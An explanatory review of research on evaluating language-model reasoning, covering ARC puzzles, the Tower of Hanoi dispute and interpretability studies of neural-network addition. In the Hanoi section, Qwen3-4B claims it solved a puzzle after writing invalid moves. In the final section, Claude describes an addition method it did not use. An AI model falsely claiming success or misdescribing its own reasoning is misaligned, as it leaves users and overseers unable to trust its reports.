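At medium reasoning effort, o3 did slightly better than people when the puzzles were given as digits, but no model came close to people when they were given as images. More reasoning improved o3's results with digits. Being able to run code helped it with images, probably because it could use image-analysis software.

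The required answer format also lowered Claude's score. Official ARC scoring rejects a correct grid if the model adds brackets around the rows or separates them with slashes. When Beger and colleagues accepted such answers, Claude's score on puzzles given as digits and solved without code rose from 60.2% to 72.5%, about the same as people's. The scores of o3 and Gemini hardly changed.

### Right answers from unintended rules

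Beger and colleagues then sorted the stated rules by hand into three categories. Intended rules captured the concept the task's designer had in mind, unintended rules fitted all the demonstrations in some other way, and incorrect rules did not fit them. Four annotators independently classified the same 192 rules, and pairs of annotators agreed on about 85% of them on average.

In one task, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Claude and a human participant both gave this rule. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the number that encodes the colour, and remove the first two. This rule is unintended because it fits the demonstrations but relies on the arbitrary numbers assigned to colours. o3's rule, to remove all the smallest objects, did not fit every demonstration.

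The table shows the rules that accompanied *correct* grids. The models had digits, code and medium effort.

| | Intended | Unintended | Incorrect | Missing or unclear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| People, all answers | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |
| People, classifiable rules only | 91.1% | 3.9% | 5.0% | – |

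Mitchell, a co-author of the study, sums this up as about 70% for the models and 90% for people. The human figure leaves out nearly a fifth of the answers because participants gave no rule or an unclear one. If all of those participants had missed the intended rule, people would have done no better than o3. That is unlikely, since someone can understand a rule and describe it badly, but the true difference may be less than 20 points. Comparing only the rules that were clearly unintended or incorrect is safer. These accompanied 27% of o3's correct grids and 7% of people's.

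Beger and colleagues also found that people used words like "shape" and "line" more often in their rules, while the models more often used words like "cell", "row" and "value". This is weak evidence that people and models think differently, because the people were describing pictures and the models were describing arrays. Nobody has tested whether people would use the same shortcuts as the models if they had to work from digits. Beger and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that they are challenging the inference that a high score on digits shows humanlike abstraction. Their results do undermine that inference, even if people would use the same shortcuts.

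Shortcuts probably have sources other than the digits. Of the rules that fitted the demonstrations, on average 30% were unintended when the puzzles were given as digits and 27% when they were given as images. However, a model that misreads an image may state a rule that only looks like a shortcut.

There is more direct evidence that models have become used to the code itself. In a preliminary experiment with a newer model, GPT-5.2, Beger and colleagues replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "!" and "&". Over two runs, accuracy on the original ARC fell from 77–81% to 63–67%. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder set from 2025, it fell from 22–23% to 13–17%. They infer that training on ARC tasks has made the model depend on the usual digits. The symbols may also cause difficulties of their own, for instance because they have other meanings in programming. But the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reports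 in *ARC-AGI-3* that Gemini 3 referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta while solving a task, although the prompt had not mentioned ARC or its colours, so the model must have learned the code in training.

### Right rules and wrong answers

With images, the models often stated the intended rule but then produced the wrong grid. The next table gives both results as shares of all 480 problems, with code and medium effort. The figures for rules stated from digits were calculated by combining the published percentages.

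| | Digits: correct grid | Digits: intended rule | Images: correct grid | Images: intended rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 75.6% | 57.3% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 57.5% | 6.9% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 46.0% | 5.8% | 23.5% |

Accuracy therefore overstated the abilities of o3 and Gemini on digits and understated the abilities of all three models on images. But on digits, Claude stated the intended rule about as often as it produced the right grid. It stated the rule as often as o3 did, though its accuracy was 20 points lower than o3's.

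Many of the failures on images came from misreading the picture. The models got the size of the grid wrong, put objects slightly out of place or matched a colour with the wrong digit. Beger and colleagues found such errors in 49% of o3's answers, 60% of Claude's and 77% of Gemini's. Reading the picture is at least partly an auxiliary factor, in Millière and Rathkopf's terms, because telling 14 columns from 15 has little to do with abstraction, though dividing a scene into objects is itself core knowledge.

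Writing out a large grid may be another obstacle for the models. On "count" tasks, whose answers are often a single row or column, o3 scored 80% with digits and people scored 61%. On "clean up" tasks, which require removing stray cells and reproducing the rest of the grid, o3 scored 47% and people scored 89%. The models also relied heavily on unintended rules in the clean-up tasks, so the size of the answer cannot explain all of the difference.

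### Whether an unintended rule is a defect

Beger and colleagues describe unintended rules as different from the ones people use, not as wrong. Dismissing them for that difference alone would be mechanistic chauvinism. But judging by the published figures, these rules also worked less well. On problems given as digits, o3's grid was correct about 96% of the time when it stated the intended rule and about 55% of the time when it stated an unintended one. Gemini's figures are almost the same, and Claude's are 77% and 36%.

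Some of this difference comes from the scoring. The answer key is based on the designer's rule, so it can count a valid alternative as an error, as with the letter strings. Harder tasks may also make solvers more likely both to use unintended rules and to make mistakes. Even so, a solver that has to guess what the designer meant does better with the intended rule.

The unintended rules also vary a lot. A rule based on the order of the digits fails when someone recolours the grid. In a task about overlapping shapes, Claude identified the bottom shape as the one that filled the smallest share of its surrounding rectangle. This rule gave the right answer for every test grid in that task, but it would fail if the bottom shape were mostly uncovered.

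Gemini's rule for a task about "inside" and "outside" is harder to fault. The rule was to remove any magenta cell that touched a stretch of background reaching the edge of the grid. Beger and colleagues classify this as unintended because it relies on connections between neighbouring cells instead of the concept of containment. Yet it is close to a precise definition of being outside something and should work for shapes of almost any size or colour, so its only fault seems to be that it differs from the rule a person would use.

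All of this assumes that the stated rules are related to how the models found their answers. In more than 90% of the cases that Beger and colleagues checked, the rule matched the model's output grid, even when both were wrong. A match shows that the rule describes the answer, but the model may have found the answer another way. Mitchell calls such rules "only a first approximation" to an explanation. The rules also vary between runs. When the researchers ran 48 problems three times, each model's rules fell into the same category all three times for only about 55% of the problems. A stated rule is therefore evidence about one attempt, and the overall percentages are more reliable than any single example.

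The researchers did not try high reasoning effort, and they used a prompt close to the one in official ARC evaluations, so other prompts might have produced better results. They also studied only ConceptARC, and tasks in the original ARC may leave less room for shortcuts.

### Five uses of one rule

Instead of asking models to describe a rule, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, tested whether models could use it in different ways. For each of 400 original ARC tasks, a model had to:

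- write a Python program that carries out the rule
- decide which of five new pairs of grids follow it
- invent a new pair that follows it
- repair a pair that breaks it
- work backwards from an "after" grid to a possible "before" grid

The five models included GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which solved 84–89% of the tasks in the ordinary way. Each model succeeded at all five uses on between 21% and 58% of the tasks, and on between 1% and 8% of 50 newly written tasks.

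Part of the drop is arithmetic, since a model that passed each of five unrelated tests 80% of the time would pass all five only 33% of the time. To allow for this, the researchers took 20 tasks on which GPT-5.4 had passed everything and tested it five more times in two ways. Testing five different uses exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, and repeating one use five times exposed a failure in 20.2%. Varying the use therefore exposed some extra failures, but most of the failure rate appeared with repetition alone.

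The models' answers also seemed inconsistent. When a model had written a correct program for a rule but made a mistake in another use of the rule, the mistaken answer agreed with the program only 21% of the time on the original tasks. The researchers conclude that models can state a rule correctly and still fail to apply it consistently. However, each use took place in a separate conversation, so the model did not have access to its program and may have inferred a different rule the second time.

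PotARCin shows that the models' grasp of a rule is uneven, but it has no human scores to show whether it is more uneven than a person's. The researchers expect a person who has learned a rule to be able to use it in related ways, which sounds reasonable, but they did not give people the five tests. For the new tasks, they checked only that members of their own team could produce the right grid. Many people who can solve an ARC task could not write a Python program for it. The models accepted between 47% and 71% of the human-made errors in the new tasks as valid, and people might miss some of those errors too.

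### ARC-AGI-3 and the dispute over memory

Newer systems have largely solved the older tests. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best entry in the 2026 competition scored 91.25% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks, up from 24.03% for the 2025 winner. The dispute about fair presentation now concerns ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. Players have to work out the rules and the goal by pressing keys or clicking on cells, and complete a series of increasingly hard levels in as few actions as possible. At launch, the best model scored 0.50%. By the summer, according to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 30.2%.

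OpenAI objected that the official set-up held its model back. A model plays through a harness, software that sends it each new frame and passes its chosen action to the game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a harness that let GPT-5.6 Sol retain its earlier reasoning and condense long conversations. With this harness, the model completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had officially got past the first.

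In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in both ways. With its Standard harness, the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. With a "Provider Adapter", it could also reuse its earlier reasoning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
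| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gave only the 99.9%. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributed the result to the software around the model. That seems too strong, because by ARC Prize's description the adapter preserves the model's own work and adds no advice about the games. People who play the games remember what they tried and why, so the adapter makes the comparison with people fairer. Someone could still argue that deciding what to write down is part of the ability, but the human testers did not have to rely on notes. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, accepts that the result is impressive but asks how robust the ability is. According to Faisal, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with an adapter by December.

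### Perception and the human baseline

The ARC Prize Foundation denies that perception or the format limits leading models on ARC-AGI-3. Its evidence is that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on a variant of one game by itself and 97.1% with a harness that researchers had designed using other games. On another game it scored 0.0% both with and without that harness. The 97.1% score shows that a model can succeed with the format if it has a suitable strategy, but not that the format has no effect on a model that must find its own.

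Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, presented the first level of one game to Gemini 3.1 Pro in four ways. When each frame was given as 4,096 numbers, the model used 200 to 300 actions and failed. With an image, it finished in 12 to 24 actions. It needed 12 when Banwait added a description of the scene, and 6 when it could also write code. People need about 10. Banwait concludes that the main obstacle is perception, not planning. This large advantage for images is the reverse of the ConceptARC results, where models did far better with digits. But Banwait ran a single trial on a single level, and the last two versions changed more than the format.

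The comparison with people also depends on who sets the standard. The Foundation tested ten members of the public on each game, and kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. When it says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it does not mean that a typical person can. For each level, the standard is the number of actions taken by a middling player among those who completed it. If that player needed *h* actions and the model needed *a*, the model's score for the level is

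(h / a)²

with a cap slightly above the human level. A model that takes twice as many actions gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth only one fifteenth of the total.

These choices lower the scores for weak play even further, but they do not account for the low scores at launch. A model that finished only the first level of every five-level game, using five times as many actions as people, would score about 0.3%, or about 1.3% without the squaring. Astra's success does not depend on the squaring either, since ARC Prize found that it used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

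## The Tower of Hanoi and limits on written working

Test-time computation is the processing a model may do while it answers. Language models get more of it mainly by writing, since every token takes another pass through the network. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that even reasoning models failed completely once familiar puzzles grew past a certain size. The dispute that followed was about whether the models had failed to reason or only failed to write out very long answers.

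### What written working adds

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a fixed number of operations one after another before it produces the next token. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) show in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that, if some standard conjectures in complexity theory hold, a transformer that answers without writing out intermediate steps cannot solve certain simple problems at every size. These include deciding whether a route connects two points in a network and tracking a machine that changes state with each symbol it reads.

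Intermediate steps help because the model can read its own text and continue from there. Merrill and Sabharwal proved how much they help for an input of length n:

| Written steps | What the transformer can do |
| --- | --- |
| About log n | Little more than without any steps |
| Proportional to n | Follow any machine with a fixed number of states |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Solve exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

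These results describe idealised transformers with the best possible parameters, and a trained model may fall well short of them. But they show that banning written working can make a task impossible for a model, not just harder. The ten-token limit on answers in Stevenson and colleagues' letter-string test was close to such a ban.

Extra processing doesn't have to take the form of text. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) presents Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that can run the same block of layers many times before it produces a token. Millière and Rathkopf use it to illustrate a computational bottleneck. In one test sentence, someone puts glow sticks in jars to make lamps and has to get larger jars because the ___ were too big. The model's answer was "jars" after a few internal steps and "glow sticks" after more. Millière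 and Rathkopf conclude that the first answer was wrong because the model had done too little processing, not because it lacked the ability.

One sentence with two possible answers is weak evidence, but Geiping and colleagues also found that extra steps raised scores on whole benchmarks. However, *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) tested Huginn on school mathematics problems and found that extra internal steps could not match written reasoning. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report by The Information that OpenAI's Astra would use the same technique, recurrent depth. If so, the length of Astra's written reasoning would not show how much processing it had done.

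### Apple's four puzzles

In the Tower of Hanoi, a stack of disks sits on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The solver has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, the solver first moves the n − 1 smaller ones out of the way, then moves the largest, and then moves the others back on top of it. The smallest possible number of moves M(n) is therefore

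M(n) = 2 × M(n − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1

Each extra disk roughly doubles the work. Five disks need 31 moves, eight need 255, ten need 1,023 and fifteen need 32,767. This let Shojaee and colleagues make the puzzle longer without changing its rules. They used three other puzzles in the same way:

- In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers swap sides along a row with one empty space, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
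- In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks by moving only the top ones.

The researchers tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models, each with and without trained reasoning, and OpenAI's o3-mini. All are from late 2024 or early 2025 and are now outdated. Claude and the DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens. They collected 25 answers for each puzzle at each size, and a program checked every move. A single illegal move made the whole answer wrong.

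On the smallest puzzles, models without written reasoning matched or outperformed the reasoning models. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but beyond some size every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. Their written reasoning grew longer as the puzzles grew, but became shorter near the collapse, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign of a fundamental limit on reasoning.

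They also put an algorithm in the prompt, so that the models only had to follow it, and their accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. This is good evidence about the Tower of Hanoi, where the algorithm specifies every move. The Checker Jumping algorithm is only a procedure for trying possible moves and backtracking from dead ends, so the model still has to do most of the searching.

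### A reply that began as a joke

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), appeared within days. Lawsen credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, but supplied the main idea, ran the experiments and noticed the most serious mistake in Apple's test. According to The Decoder, Lawsen meant the reply as a joke, but many readers took it for a serious rebuttal even though it contained many mistakes.

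The reply first argues that the models ran out of room, or stopped because the answer was getting too long. In someone else's replication, a model had described the pattern and said it would stop there "to avoid making this too long". An early version of the reply assumed that models had to write out the full list of moves at every step. In that case, 64,000 tokens would be enough for only six or seven disks, close to the size at which the models collapsed. Readers pointed out that models usually go straight to the final list, and Lawsen corrected the calculation to about ten tokens per move in a single list. At that rate, twelve disks would fit, at about 41,000 tokens, but thirteen would need about 82,000.

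The correction undermines most of the argument, because the collapse happened with far fewer than twelve disks. Lawsen acknowledges the gap and suggests that the models misjudge how much they can write and stop too early.

The complaint about River Crossing is much stronger. Apple had tested models on puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three people, which have no solution. A model that correctly answered "impossible" would have scored zero. Lawsen gives no example of a model that did so, but an item with no right answer still measures nothing. Shojaee and colleagues later dropped these items, though they explain only that the puzzle changes considerably at that size. They point out that their models had already failed with three pairs, which takes 11 moves.

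For the last argument, Lawsen asked models to write a Lua program that would print the solution for 15 disks, rather than to list the moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 did this with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen admits running too few trials for reliable statistics.

### Errors long before the limit

In their revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues answer that the models went wrong much too early for the output limit to matter. With eight disks, the first bad move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255. With ten disks, it came within about the first 100 of 1,023. *BeyondBench* (2025) gives an example from a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, on the seven-disk puzzle. At move 23, the model placed disk 5 on disk 3. It then produced invalid moves for 40 more steps and ended with a statement that all the disks had reached the target peg.

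Early errors show that the models weren't simply running out of space, but they don't show a failure to understand the puzzle. If a model gets each move right with probability 0.99, its chance of completing the list correctly is 0.99 to the power of the number of moves, which gives 73% for five disks, 8% for eight and 0.003% for ten. A small, constant error rate can therefore look like a sudden collapse. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this explanation by asking for the first moves of a ten-disk puzzle, with the disks randomly relabelled so that a memorised solution would not help. Accuracy fell as the number of moves rose, in a pattern that fitted a model of small random errors that accumulate.

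But a constant slip rate does not fit all of Apple's results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on five disks. If we take that to mean 97% accuracy, it slipped on about 0.1% of moves. At that rate it should have solved eight disks 78% of the time, but its accuracy had collapsed by that size. It also failed before move 50 with twelve disks but got past move 100 with ten. The slip rate seems to depend on the size of the puzzle, even among the early moves.

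Shojaee and colleagues also tested whether random sampling of tokens caused the errors, by making DeepSeek-R1 always pick the most likely token. The model then failed completely at eight disks, where it had scored 18.2% with random sampling. This rules out random sampling as the main cause, but a model can make occasional slips even when it always picks the most likely token.

### Shorter answers and solvable crossings

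If long answers were the whole problem, a model should do better when it writes only a few moves at a time. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested this on Gemini 2.5 Pro with three to ten disks. They asked for a fixed number of moves, put the resulting position in a new prompt and asked for more. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns and could see each other's moves, they struggled with as few as four disks, mostly making legal moves but going back and forth without reaching the goal.

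This is a problem for Lawsen's account. But the short answers added a new difficulty. The prompts explained the rules but gave no method, so a model that starts from the middle of a solution has to work out from the position alone which part of the plan comes next.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also repeated River Crossing, but used only solvable versions. A boat for two can carry at most three pairs across, a boat for three can carry at most five, and a boat for four can carry any number. Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with the two-person boat, so it did not show the failure with three pairs that Apple reported. It also solved the puzzle for 100 pairs with a four-person boat. The hardest versions had four or five pairs and a boat for three.

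The 100-pair solution is simpler than Dellibarda Varela and colleagues suggest when they count it among "highly complex tasks". With a boat for four, one pair can take each of the other pairs across in turn and come back alone. Nobody is separated from their agent, and the same two trips repeat until everyone is across, after 197 crossings. The result still shows that Gemini could write a long list of moves when the routine was simple enough. It also supports Lawsen's point that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning* warns more broadly against skipping over mundane explanations of a test result in favour of a grand hypothesis.

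### A million moves without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) split up the work much further. They used gpt-4.1-mini, a small non-reasoning model, on a 20-disk puzzle, which needs 1,048,575 moves. Each prompt contained the strategy, the current position and the previous move. The model returned one move and the resulting position, which software passed on to the next call.

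The system asked for each move at least three times and accepted an answer once it was three votes ahead of every other. It threw away any reply that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, since such replies were more likely to be wrong. If p is the chance that a single reply is right, and all the wrong replies agree with one another, the vote gives the right move with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)³)

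With p = 0.999, a model without voting would have practically no chance of making a million correct moves in a row. With voting, it gets about one move in a billion wrong, and the chance of a perfect solution rises to about 99.9%. The real system solved the puzzle without an error.

The formula assumes that errors are independent. In two trial runs on the same 10,000 steps, no step went wrong in both, but in the full run a few steps needed many more votes than expected, and one took 18 rounds. Meyerson and colleagues also found that the error rate for a single move hardly changed as they added disks. This contrasts with the early failures in Apple's long answers and suggests that the growing text around each move was part of the problem.

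Meyerson and colleagues say they tested whether the model could carry out a known method, not whether it had the insight to find one. The model also relied on the surrounding software to keep track of the position. They argue that designers should give models tiny tasks rather than roles made for people. Nobody would organise human workers this way, because they would get bored, but a model can answer the same small question a million times.

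### Newer models

More recent models get further before they fail. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested several models on nine puzzles at increasing levels of difficulty. GPT-5 Pro stayed reliable up to the fifth or sixth level on most of them, with Gemini 3 Pro close behind. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models in Apple's study, typically failed between the first and third levels on the puzzles with many constraints or steps. The Tower of Hanoi was among the puzzles on which models got furthest.

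In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tested whether Meyerson and colleagues' method works on other puzzles. They gave models the best strategy for Checker Jumping and asked for one move per call. In another version, whenever the replies disagreed, the model wrote out eight moves ahead and the system combined predictions from neighbouring positions. The table shows how often GPT-5.2, at low reasoning effort, solved the whole puzzle.

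| Checkers of each colour | Moves | One move per call | With voting | With looking ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

With voting, the model failed every time with 15 checkers of each colour but nearly always succeeded with 16. Pushkin and Abbé trace this to a few "hard steps" that a model gets wrong more than half the time. Voting makes errors on these steps more likely, because the wrong move wins the vote. The hard steps differ from one model to another, so they don't depend only on the puzzle, and a human examiner could not have identified them by looking at it. A researcher who tested only 15 checkers would have badly underestimated the model.

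Models can also fail on long problems when earlier slips play no part. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) asked models to reconstruct a hidden logical formula one term at a time. At each step, they supplied the correct earlier terms, so previous mistakes could not matter. The model had to cancel those terms out of new data and find the next one, which takes more work as the formula grows. Accuracy on that single step still collapsed, though later in leading models than in small ones. The researchers did not see the same collapse when the models could write and run code. As with code in the analogy tests, this result shows what the model can do together with a computer.

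### Which ability each version measures

The various Tower of Hanoi tests share a name but ask for rather different things.

| Version | What the model receives | What it has to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apple's standard test | The rules | Find a method and carry it out in full |
| Apple's test with the algorithm | The rules and a method | Carry it out in full |
| Lawsen's program | The name of the puzzle | State a method |
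| Meyerson and colleagues' system | A method, the position and the last move | Apply the method once per call |

Lawsen's test is the most direct check of whether a model knows the procedure. But the recursive solution is a standard programming exercise, so a model could write the program from memory. Shojaee and colleagues excluded code for this reason, and compared its use to a student's complaint that software could do the integrals in a maths exam. The same familiarity weakens their own test, because if the models already know the method, a full list of moves mostly tests whether they can carry it out and gives little evidence of whether they can solve a new problem.

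It is less clear whether the length of the list is an auxiliary factor. It meets Millière and Rathkopf's first condition, since models did much better when they only had to write a program. Whether it meets the second, independence from the ability being tested, depends on the claim. Shojaee and colleagues count the execution of logical steps as part of reasoning, and on that definition a long list is a fair test of reasoning, though not of whether a model can devise a plan. Their results support the conclusion that reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out a procedure over hundreds of steps in a single answer. They are not enough to show that the models lack generalisable problem-solving abilities.

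None of these teams gave the puzzles to people. Gary Marcus's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, defends Apple's conclusion but concedes that many people make mistakes with eight disks. Those people can usually see the disks. A model that starts listing moves right away is more like a person calling out moves without a board, who can reread the earlier moves but has no record of where the disks are now. At five seconds a move, that person would need about 85 minutes for ten disks and more than 45 hours for fifteen. We would not conclude from a mistake at move 40 that they could not reason.

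Marcus replies that people invented computers to do long, tedious calculations correctly, so human errors on such tasks don't justify a machine's. Accuracy is a reasonable thing to demand of a tool. But Marcus also points out that a program from 1957 could solve the puzzle, and nobody takes that program's accuracy as proof that it reasons in general. Perfect execution is therefore a poor test of whether a language model reasons.

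A sensible person asked to solve the puzzle for fifteen disks would probably explain the rule or write a program, and would ask whether the full list of 32,767 moves was necessary. None of the tests measured this judgement. Apple's prompt required the complete list and Lawsen's required a program, so the model could not choose in either case. The model that described the pattern and stopped at least told the reader that its list was incomplete, whereas Qwen3-4B wrote dozens of invalid moves and claimed to have solved the puzzle. A checker that accepts only a complete and correct list gives both of them zero.

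## Addition by methods people do not use

Critics can deny a model credit for right answers if they learn that it found them in an unfamiliar way. Millière and Rathkopf call this mechanistic chauvinism and sum it up in the slogan "all cognitive kinds are *human* cognitive kinds".

Their argument depends on distinguishing a giant table of memorised sums from a general algorithm that no person uses. Researchers have analysed the inner workings of several real networks that add, and some are hard to classify as either.

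### Adding on a circle

Modular addition is addition that wraps around, as on a clock. A meeting that starts at 10 and lasts three hours ends at 1, so 10 + 3 = 1 (mod 12). In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions, and the network was trained on the answers to 30% of them. It eventually got nearly all the others right, which a table of the training examples could not do.

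The researchers then worked out its method, which was to place the numbers on circles and add them by rotation:

1. The network turns each number a into a point on a circle, with coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa). Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k sets how far apart neighbouring numbers are on the circle.
2. It combines the points for a and b using two identities from school trigonometry:
   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
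   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)
3. For every possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)). This reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer, because the angle is then zero or a whole number of turns.
4. It adds up the results for several values of k and picks the answer with the highest total.

The network used five values of k, because with only one circle the right answer barely beats its neighbours. The meeting example shows the problem, with 12 in place of 113 and two circles instead of five:

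| Possible answer to 10 + 3 | Circle with k = 1 | Circle with k = 5 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 12 or 2 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 11 or 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 7 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

On the first circle alone, the right answer leads by only 0.13. With both circles, it leads by 1.

Nanda and colleagues checked their account by altering the network. They replaced the activity of 433 of the 512 neurons in its middle layer with simple formulas in sines and cosines, and its accuracy did not change. When they removed everything from its output except the five frequencies, it performed slightly better. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometry outside transformers, in a network that generates images.

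This is a very clear case of a general method that people do not use. Its generality is limited, however, because the network can only add modulo 113, whereas a person who understands clocks can easily imagine one with 113 hours, or 114.

### Memorised answers that hide the method

The same network also provides the clearest example of an interfering mechanism, one of the auxiliary factors in Millière and Rathkopf's taxonomy. For the first 1,400 passes through the training examples, it memorised answers. Over the next 8,000 passes it developed the rotation method, but it still did badly on new sums. It shed the memorised answers only between about 9,400 and 14,000 passes, and its performance on new sums then improved suddenly. Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay, a training rule that keeps shrinking the network's parameters. Weight decay favours the rotation method because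 it needs smaller parameters than the memorised answers do. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes the memorised answers as "noise" that heavily hampers the general method until the network sheds them.

Someone who tested the network on new sums after 9,000 passes would have concluded that it had only memorised. But when Nanda and colleagues kept only the five key frequencies in its output, the errors began to fall long before they did in the intact network. Both of Millière and Rathkopf's conditions for excusing a low score therefore hold, because removing the memorised answers improved performance and remembering particular sums is independent of being able to add. An evaluator could hardly have made this allowance at the time, though, because the researchers identified those frequencies from the finished network. The network's method of adding was also still improving during the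 cleanup, so interference from memorised answers explains only part of the delay.

Millière and Rathkopf suggest that rival methods can also interfere with each other in a fully trained network. They cite *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which found that small changes in design led networks trained to add modulo 59 to use different methods. Some used the rotation method, which the researchers call the Clock. Others used the Pizza, in which the network finds the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle and works out which slice it lies in.

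The Pizza method fails on a circle when the two numbers being added are opposite each other. On a clock face, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8, so both pairs have their midpoint at the centre and the network cannot distinguish 1 + 7 from 2 + 8. One Pizza network got only 32.8% of sums right with a single circle. It got 100% with all six of its circles, because numbers that are opposite each other on one circle are not opposite on another. The parallel copies in this network mostly corrected each other's errors, so Zhong and colleagues' results are better evidence of cooperation than of interference.

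*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that Clock and Pizza networks carry out the same algorithm if it is described abstractly enough. Two methods can therefore count as the same or different depending on the level of detail, which makes it harder to dismiss a machine for using a different method from ours.

### How a language model adds 36 and 59

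These small networks learned only modular arithmetic, but language models learn ordinary addition from text. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found two parallel paths. One path estimates the sum by adding something near 36 to something near 60, to get roughly 92. The other uses only the last digits and a memorised rule that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Combining the two results gives 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

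When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. They found no sign of that procedure in the network. They propose that the model learned to add and to explain addition in separate ways, and that its explanations imitate those in its training text. For the same reason, the rules that models stated for visual puzzles may not be the ones they used.

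People's explanations of how they add are weak evidence that they add differently from Claude. Anthropic points out that people do not know all the details of how their own brains work either. Many of us would probably check 36 + 59 by noticing that the answer must be a bit under 100 and end in 5. Comparing Claude's hidden method with a textbook procedure holds it to an idealised picture of human arithmetic, which is part of what Buckner calls anthropofabulation.

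The last-digit rule is also more flexible than an entry in a table of sums. The researchers found that the model used it in a table of astronomical observations to predict that a measurement of about 39 minutes, begun at minute 6, would end at minute 45. The model also used it to date a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal numbers its volumes from 1960, so the model added 36 to 1959 and got 1995. When the researchers replaced the rule for 6 and 9 with the rule for 9 and 9, the model's answer changed to 1998, as expected if the model was using the rule. These are a few selected examples, and Anthropic says that its method reveals only part of what happens inside the model.

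### One method or many small rules

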